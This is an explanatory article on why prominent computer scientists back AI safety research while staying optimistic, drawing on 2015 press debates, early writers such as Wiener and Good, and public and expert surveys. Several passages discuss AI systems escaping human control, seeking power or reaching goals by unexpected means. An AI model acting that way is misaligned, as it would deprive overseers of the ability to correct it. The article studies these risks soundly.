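# Leading computer scientists who call for AI safety research while staying optimistic about AI

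## Who is meant, and why their position looks contradictory

AI safety research is work on making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend and preventing serious harm from their failure or misuse. Many of the best-known computer scientists have called for more of it. Most of them also expect AI to succeed and do a great deal of good, and several helped invent the methods behind today's systems. Outsiders often find this combination odd because someone who asks for research into a danger is presumably worried about it. For a while, journalists also reported that the people who really understood AI were not worried at all.

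### The dispute of 2015

That claim was loudest in 2015. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates had each publicly warned about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. None of the three did AI research. In Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), the journalist Erik Sofge replied that "genuine A.I. researchers" were "not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them". The magazine's earlier *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) had said that the researchers who did worry a lot about it were an "extreme minority". Sherman (2015) made a similar point in Fortune in March, in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*. In May the writer Ramez Naam, in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks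 of AI?* (2015), contrasted the three celebrities' views with those of four researchers: Oren Etzioni, Michael Littman, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng.

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Naam the same month, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, with a list of eminent researchers who did take the danger seriously. He also doubted that there were two camps, since as he read them, both the sceptics and the worried wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and nobody to panic. Viktoriya Krakovna, in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015), summarised the shared view as "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". She was hardly neutral, since she had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had just organised an open letter in favour of such research. Ng does not fit this description well, because he thought work on the problem was premature.

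Still, the quotations in Naam's post support Alexander better than Naam's argument does. Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called it unrealistic to fear computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us". But in the same passage he warned of trading algorithms that crash the economy and power grids that overreact to fluctuations and black out large areas, and he wanted such worries to "play a central role" in how people develop AI. Sofge's choice of experts is also out of date. He relied on LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of machine learning, in which software learns from data instead of following rules written by hand. Bengio later chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl), a survey of the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks to which more than 100 experts contributed.

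Two claims appear to conflict. The first is that many leading researchers want more AI safety research. The second, which has some survey support, is that people with technical training worry less about AI, on average, than the general public does. The claims would conflict only if wanting the research required being more worried than most people, or if the leading researchers were typical of everyone with technical training. Neither condition is obviously true, and how far each fails depends on the kind of research, who counts as a leading researcher, and the kind of optimism.

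### What the research covers

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) collects several definitions of the field, which differ in scope. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, defines it as the search for the causes of "unintended behavior in machine learning systems" and for tools that make such systems reliable. Wikipedia's definition is wider and includes accidents, misuse and "other harmful consequences". A criminal's use of a well-behaved AI system to plan a theft is therefore an AI safety problem under the wider definition but not the narrower one. *What Is AI Safety?* also divides the research into theoretical work on possible harms, experiments that help people understand current systems, and experiments on preventing or reducing the harm those systems do.

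Most of the argument in the field is about alignment, the attempt to give an AI system the goals that its designers and users intend. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), shows how this can go wrong with the hypothetical example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner wanted bottles that people would buy, but may go bankrupt from unsalable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory did exactly as instructed, but the instruction left out most of what the owner cared about, and the machinery ran too fast for anyone to notice in time.

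Wiener's factory has no will or feelings, so it is a useful test of the reassurances of 2015. Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told people not to confuse intelligence with autonomy, and said a smart computer would not create its own goals. Ng said that few of the people he talked to thought the field was on a path to "sentience and consciousness". Both may have been right, but that would not protect the owner of the bottle factory. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made this reply to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They were worried about giving a task to an optimising system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, when the results are hard to predict and perhaps impossible to reverse.

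A bankrupt bottler is a long way from existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Extending the example that far requires assuming that the system is very capable, that it controls a great deal, and that people cannot correct it once it is running. Researchers disagree about those assumptions much more than about the basic fault. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University who had contributed to the 2015 open letter, told Popular Science that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". He still thought researchers could reasonably aim to keep systems from reaching their goals in ways nobody could have anticipated, which is the problem in the bottle factory example.

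Calling for more safety research commits a researcher to fairly little, because they may be thinking only of power grids and mortgage software. When someone cites a famous researcher in support of AI safety, it is worth finding out which part of the field the researcher meant.

### What makes a researcher prominent

The people named in these arguments usually count as leading computer scientists on one of a few grounds. Some have won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, as Bengio, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton did jointly for 2018, or a Nobel Prize, as Hinton did in physics in 2024. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, which 1,200 universities were using in 2015, according to Slate Star Codex. Others write papers that colleagues cite very often, or lead a large laboratory. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and won a Nobel Prize in chemistry,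 would qualify on more than one of these grounds.

Nearly all of these honours reward people for making AI work or explaining how it works. They are good evidence that a person knows what current systems do and why they fail, but weaker evidence that the person can forecast how much more powerful systems will affect society. People who disagree about the risks also hold the same honours. LeCun shares a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, who became far more worried than he did.

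In *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017), Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, described another difficulty with counting names. Quotations can establish that concern is no longer a fringe view, she wrote, but it is hard to see how opinion is distributed without knowing how many names there are in total and which of them get into print. A list of ten laureates would look the same whether they spoke for most of the field or for a small part of it.

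### Three kinds of optimism

The word "optimist" adds to the confusion, because people use it for at least three different beliefs: that AI will become very capable, that it will do more good than harm, and that people can solve its safety problems. A researcher may hold any of these without the others.

Confidence that AI will become very capable is the kind of optimism that most often leads towards safety research. Ng was less confident. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars, which might be a serious problem in hundreds of years but which nobody could usefully work on now. He was unworried because he doubted AI's progress. He said human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms", and pointed out that translation programs had read more text than any person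 could in a lifetime and still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. The same article mentions Hassabis, who expected more from AI than Ng did. He thought it "could be world changing", and he had made an ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google.

Ng's argument made sense given its premise, but advances in AI since 2015 have badly weakened that premise, so his old remarks are poor evidence that researchers should be calm today. Confidence in further progress is not enough reason for alarm either, because anyone who accepts Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy can expect brilliant machines and fear them very little.

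Someone can believe that AI will do more good than harm and still think it carries a serious risk. A person who puts the chance of a good outcome at 90 percent and the chance of a disaster at 10 percent is, in the language of the surveys, a net optimist, meaning a respondent who thinks good outcomes are more likely than bad ones. That person still has good reason to fund research that might reduce the 10 percent to 5. Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, then president and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, took a similar position in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015). According to Microsoft's summary, *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*, they expected AI to save many thousands of lives now lost to road accidents and hospital errors. They also held that computer scientists must keep investigating a possible loss of control "even if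 we judge the risks to be very small" and distant.

Etzioni complained that gloomy predictions leave out AI's potential benefits. Dafoe and Russell replied that nobody accuses nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity. The comparison is a fair defence of safety research, which takes little away from those benefits. It would be a weaker defence of stopping AI development, because anyone arguing for that would have to count the lives AI might have saved, as Etzioni wanted.

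The remaining reason for optimism is the belief that people can solve the problem. Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft, said in an interview quoted in The Week's *Bill Gates* that he fundamentally did not expect humans to lose control of AI. The reason he gave was that "we will be very proactive in terms of how we field AI systems". His forecast depends on people taking precautions, so it would be a mistake to cite his confidence as grounds for doing less. Other optimists think that ordinary engineering will deal with any trouble as it arises, and their optimism does count against a special research effort. Horvitz and these optimists could give the same answer in a survey that asks only how likely a good outcome is.

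### Turing, Wiener and Good

Early concerns about AI came from inside the field as well as outside it. Alan Turing, who laid the mathematical foundations of computing, raised the subject in a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951. Turing (1951), *Can digital computers think?*, said that even if people kept thinking machines subservient, say by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the species would feel greatly humbled. He called the danger "something which can give us anxiety", in a passage that Wilks (2019), *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes in shortened form. His more famous remark, that we should "expect the machines to take control", comes from another talk of about the same date, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, although Slate Star Codex credits it to the first. Turing was predicting more than warning, and neither passage calls for research. Wiener came much closer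 to calling for it. He had seen draughts programs learn to beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, and he concluded that human understanding of machines should keep pace with their performance to ward off disaster. He also wanted people to check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was the most hopeful of the three. Good (1962), *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, looked forward to machines that would take over the hardest problems of science, guessed that they would arrive in 1978, and wanted them "properly 'motivated'" and eventually under United Nations control. Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It said the machine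 would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* preserves. Gizmodo has pointed out that writers who quote Good almost always omit both the opening claim and the condition, and the quotation in Slate Star Codex also stops just before the condition.

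## Do programmers worry less about AI?

Some of the evidence that technical people are calmer about AI than the general public comes from a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Baobao Zhang, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, ran it with Allan Dafoe, who two years earlier had joined Russell in defending worries about AI against Etzioni. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that 58 percent of people with computer science or programming experience supported developing AI, compared with 31 percent of people without it. But technical people's answers give a rather different impression when the questions are about AI's problems.

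### Support for developing AI

The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 people from its online panel and kept 2,000 who matched the adult population on gender, age, race and education, according to the Center for the Governance of AI, the Oxford group where Zhang and Dafoe did the work. Each respondent read a short definition of AI with five examples of its use, such as translation or disease diagnosis, and then rated developing AI on a scale from strong support to strong opposition. Overall, 41 percent supported it, 22 percent opposed it, and the rest were neutral or did not know.

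"Programmers" is too narrow a term for the 735 respondents with experience. They made up more than a third of the sample, so many of them can never have written software for a living. Only 195 respondents had a degree in computer science or engineering, and some of those degrees may have been in fields such as civil engineering.

People who have programmed might also support AI for reasons unrelated to programming. They may be richer, younger or more often male than other people, and all three traits were linked to more support in this survey. Zhang and Dafoe therefore ran a regression, which estimates how strongly each trait is linked to support among people who are alike in the other traits. The traits included age, gender, race, education, income, politics and religion. The researchers reported the results in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around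 the average.

In the tables that the Center for the Governance of AI published with the survey, programming experience predicts 0.30 standard deviations more support. If the answers followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the ranking to above about 62 percent of respondents. Many programmers are still unenthusiastic, but no other trait in the table predicts a bigger increase. An income above $100,000, compared with one below $30,000, predicts an increase about half as large.

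A computer science or engineering degree adds almost nothing, only 0.05, on top of programming experience and a college education, which the regression counts separately. Although 56 percent of degree holders supported AI, most of them had presumably programmed, and all had been to college. The 0.05 is also imprecise because there were so few degree holders, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about -0.13 and 0.23.

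Zhang and Dafoe asked the same question about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Support was lower, at 45 percent among people with programming experience and 23 percent among people without. Programming experience again predicted more support (by 0.36 standard deviations), while the degree predicted no difference. Programmers' greater support therefore extended beyond applications such as translation software and photo tagging to more ambitious AI.

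### Ratings of AI's problems

Respondents also rated how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage problems with AI, such as surveillance, cyber attacks, biased hiring software and autonomous weapons. Each person rated five problems, chosen at random from a list of 13, on a scale from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). The averages all fell between 2.47 and 2.62, so the public thought everything on the list mattered.

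Here the two kinds of technical background change places. The degree predicts ratings 0.35 points lower, and programming experience makes no difference.

| What respondents judged | Programming experience | Computer science or engineering degree |
|---|---|---|
| Support for developing AI (standard deviations) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Support for developing high-level machine intelligence (standard deviations) | 0.36 | about 0 |
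| Importance of managing an AI problem (points on the 0–3 scale) | -0.01 | -0.35 |

In this survey, people with programming experience were more supportive of AI, but with other traits held constant they did not rate its problems as less important. Degree holders did rate the problems as less important, but their degrees added no measurable support. The claim that "programmers worry less" mixes these two findings about overlapping groups. Zhang and Dafoe blur the distinction too, because their text lists programming experience among the stronger predictors of how people rated the problems, while their footnote and table point to the degree.

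The -0.35 also describes the effect of a degree on only the baseline problem, which has no row of its own in the table and appears to be hiring bias. The model includes interactions, so the effect of a degree can differ from one problem to another. To find the effect for any other problem, a reader would have to add a correction to the -0.35, and the table omits the corrections for lack of space. Zhang and Dafoe do say that degree holders rated all 13 problems as less important, but they base this on a chart of each group's answers, which doesn't adjust for age or income.

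A difference of 0.35 is large for this survey. People aged 54 to 72 rated the problems higher than people under 38 by the same amount. Degree holders were less concerned than other people, but a difference of this size would still leave a typical rating above 2, the score for "somewhat important".

Only a few of the 13 problems closely concern AI safety research in the narrow sense. The closest are value alignment, which Zhang and Dafoe described to respondents as keeping AI systems safe and in line with human values, and critical failures of AI systems. A computer scientist who gave hiring bias a low score might have given alignment a high one, but the published table doesn't show whether this happened.

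The importance ratings are a rough measure. The public gave critical failures the lowest average rating, even though the description mentioned accidents that kill at least 10 percent of humanity. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that respondents rated the problem low because they thought it improbable. That is hard to reconcile with the respondents' own estimates, which put the average chance of such failures affecting large numbers of Americans within ten years at 55 percent, and respondents probably did not mean both answers literally.

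### The contrast with well-known researchers

In their chapter on AI's problems, Zhang and Dafoe suggest that degree holders may support AI more because they see its problems as less important. This fits the simple percentages but not the regression, in which the degree adds almost no support for AI. The chapter does not mention the leading computer scientists who were calling for safety research when the survey came out.

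Zhang discussed the contrast in the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a podcast interview released the same month. She said news coverage gives the impression that people concerned about AI safety tend to have technical backgrounds, but the survey showed concern among people without them. Her examples were women and people with low incomes or little education, who were the least supportive of developing AI. When the interviewer asked why degree holders and people with experience answered so differently, Zhang said she did not have a very good explanation and noted that experience was "a lower bar".

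Her contrast is less puzzling than it sounds, because the news and the survey concern different things. News coverage gives an impression of what share of prominent worried people are technical, while the survey measured how worried the average technical person is. Journalists writing about the dangers of AI look for people who can explain it, so most of the worried people they quote could be computer scientists even if most computer scientists were calm. The survey's sample, with 195 degree holders from every branch of engineering, probably included no leading AI researchers, so its results could hardly contradict what those researchers believe.

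Zhang and Dafoe noticed a similar mismatch over gender. In the survey, women were less supportive of high-level machine intelligence than men were. Some writers had claimed that mainly men worried about advanced AI, and had explained this by saying, for example, that biased software doesn't harm men. The survey suggests that the best-known people who worried about AI were not representative of everyone who did.

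### AI experts and the public

People who work on AI are a more relevant comparison for the leading researchers than everyone who has ever programmed. In *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of the same Center for the Governance of AI study, Zhang and Dafoe compared AI experts with the public. They asked the public whether high-level machine intelligence would be good or bad for humanity in the long run, and scored the answers from -2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good). The public's average was -0.17, or slightly bad. Zhang and Dafoe calculated 0.08, or slightly good, for AI experts, using answers from a 2016 survey of researchers.

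The experts were probably more hopeful than their published score of 0.08 suggests. On average, they gave an extremely good outcome a 27 percent chance and an extremely bad one 9 percent, and those two answers contribute 0.36 to the score. The total could fall to 0.08 only if the experts thought a moderately bad outcome much likelier than a moderately good one, which would be strange in a group that Zhang and Dafoe describe as expecting more benefit than harm. The same calculation for the public gives a result close to the published -0.17. The two scores also do not measure quite the same thing. Members of the public each picked one outcome, while the experts assigned probabilities to all of them. The experts were also given a stricter definition, which required machines to be better than every human at every task.

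All of this predates ChatGPT. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is a newer and larger comparison from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and, between August and October, 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. The adults came from a standing panel recruited at random from home addresses. To find the experts, Pew listed authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences from 2023 and 2024, identified 8,377 people who seemed eligible, and emailed nearly all of them. About 12 percent responded.

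The conferences included trade shows and events on ethics and law as well as the big research meetings. Two-thirds of the respondents worked at a college or university and a fifth at private companies. Forty percent were students, and 74 percent were men. Few would count as leading researchers, but all said their work or research related to AI, so their answers are more useful here than those of the 2018 programmers.

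The experts were far more optimistic about AI than the public. 47 percent of the experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11 percent of the public. 15 percent of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51 percent of the public. Over the next 20 years, 56 percent of the experts expected AI to be good for the United States, as did 17 percent of the public. The experts were also less likely to think that AI would probably do major harm to humans (20 percent, compared with 35 percent of the public).

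The low response rate is an obvious weakness, since people who like AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, but it cannot easily account for a gap this wide. For the experts as a whole to be no more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on the country, at most about 12 percent of non-respondents could have expected a good effect, a smaller share than among the public. The shortage of women does not explain much either. Female experts were less hopeful than male ones (36 percent against 63 percent), but in an expert group with equal numbers of each, about 50 percent would still have been hopeful.

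On regulation, however, the experts and the public nearly agree. McClain and colleagues asked whether people were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. About six in ten of the public and 56 percent of the experts chose "not far enough". Fifty-five percent of the experts had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59 percent of the public. The experts were also about as likely as the public to want more control over how AI affects their own lives.

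### Why technical people might be calmer

Technical people may worry less because they understand how AI works and can dismiss fears that come from films. They may also expect slower progress. In the 2018 survey, the median degree holder put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2068 at 73 percent, while the median for everyone else was 88 percent. Part of their calm may therefore have come, like Ng's, from expecting slow progress, and that part should have faded as AI improved.

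But knowledge seems to change what people worry about at least as much as it reduces their worry. The experts in the Pew study were as worried as the public about biased decisions by AI, with 55 percent of each group highly concerned, and slightly more worried about inaccurate information (70 percent against 66 percent). They were also more likely to expect AI to harm elections (61 percent against 50 percent) and almost twice as likely to think that truck drivers would lose jobs.

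The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, polled Americans in October 2025 and scored their knowledge of the subject. People with low scores were less enthusiastic about calls for safe development and more inclined to let companies guide it. People who worked in the technology industry or described themselves as advanced or expert tended to hold similar views. They supported regulation but were more open to company involvement. Because the institute is a campaign group, its results deserve some caution, especially its scoring of knowledge, but they suggest that professional confidence about AI may not simply reflect understanding.

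People who have programmed may also worry less because they have more money and more secure jobs. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that people whose work machines could take over are less enthusiastic about AI, and cited an OECD analysis which found that women, less educated people and people on low incomes hold the jobs most at risk. The risk of losing work to machines probably explains some of the difference between rich and poor, but it does not fully explain the difference between people who have programmed and people who have not, because the 0.30 difference remains after the regression controls for income, education and employment. These controls are crude, however. They distinguish people with jobs from people without, but not a software engineer from a cashier, and 303 respondents declined to give their income.

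The Pew results partly fit this explanation, because only 25 percent of the experts were highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs, compared with 56 percent of the public. Yet about half or more of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of software engineers. One told interviewers they were excited about automating code, even though it was "in competition with my job". Ordinary people also worry about more than their own jobs. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion polls by the Center for the Governance of AI, reports that most people in North America and Europe did not expect AI to replace them in the next few years, but that people generally thought it more likely to raise unemployment than to lower it. If job security were the main reason for the programmers' support in 2018, that support ought to have weakened now that AI can write software too. Repeating the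 survey with the same questions would test this fairly directly.

Self-selection may matter more than either of these. People who find computers exciting learn to program, and people who find AI sinister are unlikely to spend years presenting papers about it. In that case, programmers were calm about AI before they began technical work, rather than becoming calmer because of it. This selection effect would fit the 2018 result on support rather well, because dabbling in code, which mostly takes interest, predicted support, while a completed degree added nothing further. It explains less well why degree holders rated AI's problems as less important.

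A single survey cannot show whether learning to program changes how much people worry about AI or whether the people who choose to learn already differed. Separating the two would require following the same people from before their first programming course until some years into their careers. The Pew data on AI experts have the same ambiguity. Among experts at universities, 60 percent had little or no confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts at private companies. Working for a company may build trust in companies, or people who distrust them may prefer to stay at universities. The experts at companies were also somewhat more likely to expect AI to be good for the country (63 percent against 55 percent).

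Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) offers some evidence against the idea that programmers like AI because they trust the firms that make it. In its 2018 data, trust in companies, governments or international bodies did not predict support for developing AI. By contrast, studies of attitudes to genetically modified food and nanotechnology have found that people who trust the institutions involved are more willing to accept the technology. Zhang and Dafoe had not planned their analysis in advance, so the result is only suggestive.

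Finally, programmers seem calm about AI partly because people mistake support for a technology for a belief that it is safe. In 2018, many Americans supported AI without assuming it was safe. Forty-one percent supported developing it, and 82 percent agreed that AI or robots need careful management, so more than half of AI's supporters must also have wanted it managed carefully.

Among the Pew experts, 56 percent were more worried about too little regulation than too much, but only 15 percent were more concerned than excited about AI. So at least 41 percent worried more about too little regulation without being mainly concerned about AI. Regulation is broader than safety research, and these experts may have been thinking more of privacy or misinformation than of a loss of control. But people who work on AI are commonly hopeful about it and still want close oversight.

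## What machine learning researchers say in surveys

The main source on the opinions of people who publish machine learning research is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Pew, by contrast, found some of its experts at trade shows and at events on ethics and law. Katja Grace ran the first AI Impacts survey in 2016 and repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. She warned in 2017 that quotations cannot show how opinion is distributed. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent of the researchers thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

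### The AI Impacts surveys

For each survey, Grace's team wrote to people who had recently published at leading venues. The first two surveys covered the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. The 2022 survey had 738 participants and a response rate of 17 percent. For 2023, the team added three more conferences and a journal, and emailed everyone whose address they could find, about 20,000 people. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that 2,778 took part, or 15 percent of those contacted, and said they believed it was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. The results of the 2024 survey were still to come when Grace described the series in October 2025.

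Few of the respondents are famous. Graduate students also publish at NeurIPS, and the median respondent in 2023 had spent five years in their area of AI. But seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was, according to the journal version of the study, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published under the same title in 2025.

In one question, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. The surveys define this as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then assigned probabilities totalling 100 percent to five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, good, neutral, bad and extremely bad. The example given for extremely good was a rapid increase in human flourishing, and the example for extremely bad was human extinction. Some respondents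 also answered a separate question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wanted safety research prioritised more | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Number who answered the question on safety research | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |

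Even in 2016, few researchers wanted less safety research. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) puts the figure at 12 percent.

Demand for safety research grew a great deal, but researchers' median estimate of the chance of disaster did not rise. Between 2022 and 2023, their average estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 percent to 9, while demand for safety research rose slightly. In the same period, after ChatGPT, the date by which they gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance moved from 2060 to 2047. Most of the growth in demand came earlier, when that date had moved by only a year, so a feeling that powerful AI was suddenly close can't explain it. Researchers did become less hopeful about extremely good outcomes as demand grew, and they may also have met more examples of AI systems going wrong.

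The 70 percent figure reflects support for a broad range of research. Grace and colleagues defined AI safety research as any AI research aimed mainly at minimising risks rather than making systems more capable. Their examples ranged from long-term existential risk to policy research on how the public could benefit most from AI. Half the respondents in 2023 also saw an example about measuring and reducing bias, which made no detectable difference to their answers. A respondent could have answered "much more" out of a wish for fairer hiring software or a fear of extinction.

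A narrower set of questions dealt with alignment. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable system delivers "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", as Wiener's bottle factory did. In 2023, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. These answers are a weaker endorsement than the 70 percent figure suggests, and they are better evidence of researchers' views on alignment in particular.

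The team also asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity. Thirty-five percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. Since 70 percent wanted more safety research, many of those people must have preferred the current pace or a faster one.

That balance may have changed. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two results are only loosely comparable, because favouring a slowdown differs from saying that slower progress would make you most optimistic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel that includes AI scientists, economists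 and successful forecasters raised its estimates of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026.

### Optimists who expect a real chance of disaster

In 2023, 68.3 percent of respondents were net optimists, but 48.4 percent of those optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 58.6 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good outcome. Nearly two-thirds of all respondents put some probability on both extremes.

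Multiplying the first two figures shows that about 33 percent of all respondents were net optimists who gave disaster at least a 5 percent chance. Of all respondents, 57.8 percent gave it at least that chance. So the worried and hopeful researchers in this sample overlapped, with optimists making up about 57 percent of those who saw a substantial risk of catastrophe.

An invented example shows how one person can hold both views. Suppose a researcher gives an extremely good outcome a 30 percent chance, a good one 30 percent, a neutral one 20 percent, a bad one 15 percent and an extremely bad one 5 percent. Good outcomes add up to 60 percent and bad ones to 20, so she is a net optimist. Her answers can also be turned into a single score, with 2 points for extremely good, 1 for good, 0 for neutral, -1 for bad and -2 for extremely bad. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding up gives:

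0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.15 × (-1) + 0.05 × (-2) = 0.65

So she is an optimist by this measure too, with a score more than halfway from neutral to good. Her 5 percent chance of disaster lowers that score by only 0.10. If safety research turned that entire risk into a chance of a neutral outcome, her score would rise from 0.65 to 0.75, a gain that looks too small to justify the effort.

The improvement looks small because extinction counts as only twice as bad on this scale as an outcome that is bad on balance. Most people would score extinction much lower. If it scored -15 instead of -2, her total would be exactly zero, and any lower score would make her forecast bad overall. She would still be a net optimist in the surveyors' sense, because her probabilities would not have changed.

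However, she can want safety research without settling on a scale. If the extremely bad outcome is extinction, research that cut the risk from 5 percent to 4 percent would save, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive. She might still oppose the research if she thought, as Ng did in 2015, that nobody could usefully start yet, or if it would seriously delay the benefits she expects. But neither objection follows from being optimistic about AI.

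Her 5 percent is also the median answer in all three surveys. In 2023, 82 percent of researchers thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, which is the kind of behaviour that makes alignment difficult. They thought it much less likely that systems would take actions to gain power, and rated this the least likely of the 11 traits listed.

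### Objections to the surveys

Critics have objected to who paid for the surveys, how Grace's team worded the questions, and who chose to answer. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support work on AI risk, paid for the research. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* linked the research to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and is increasingly concerned about AI as a threat to humanity. Critics of the movement say this concern with speculative futures distracts from harms AI already does, for example to privacy and labour rights.

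Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that money for such surveys is easy to find, so her team has little reason to flatter funders. Much of the money went to respondents, at $50 each, to get answers from people who would otherwise not bother. It would be odd to spend $100,000 reducing bias and then introduce bias to please a funder.

This answers a charge of dishonesty well, but it is a weaker answer to the milder complaint that people who already worry about extinction chose what to ask about. The best protection against that is openness, and AI Impacts does well by publishing its questions and the anonymised answers.

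The wording of the questions matters more. Grace and colleagues put three versions of the extinction question to respondents, each to a different random group. Every version was about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the 2023 question | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
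| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of advanced AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction. Presumably the mention of losing control gave respondents a vivid story, and vivid stories seem more likely. The averages are also well above the 9 percent that respondents gave to "extremely bad" outcomes when they had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes. A researcher's answer of 5 percent is a rough indication of seriousness and should not be treated as a measurement.

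In one study that Grace and colleagues discuss, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The low estimates came from people who had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and who answered in the form "1 in X". AI researchers who write 5 percent may therefore mean a much smaller chance.

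Grace doubts that respondents were rounding up tiny probabilities, and she is probably right. Someone who guessed one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and many respondents gave figures well above 5. But the graduates may have had no settled number in mind before the question suggested one, and the same could be true of machine learning researchers. Grace also points out that respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest. This is weaker support than it seems, because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to think about it.

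Grace also concedes that the phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers futures in which people survive but no longer control anything important, so the surveys cannot show how much of the 5 percent is for literal extinction. She suspects the share may be low, since some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster. A headline that gives 5 percent as the risk of everyone dying therefore goes beyond the evidence.

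Finally, 85 percent of the researchers contacted in 2023 did not take part, and those unconcerned about AI's risks may have been more likely to ignore the email. Grace's team tried to prevent this by keeping the subject vague. The opening screen of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) described "a study of progress in artificial intelligence" and did not mention danger. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95 percent reached the end, so few can have quit when the questions turned to extinction.

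The team also checked whether people with a special interest in AI risk had pushed up the median. Only about 10 percent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median estimate for the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 percent. This is Grace's best argument, and it rules out the possibility that a few committed activists produced the result.

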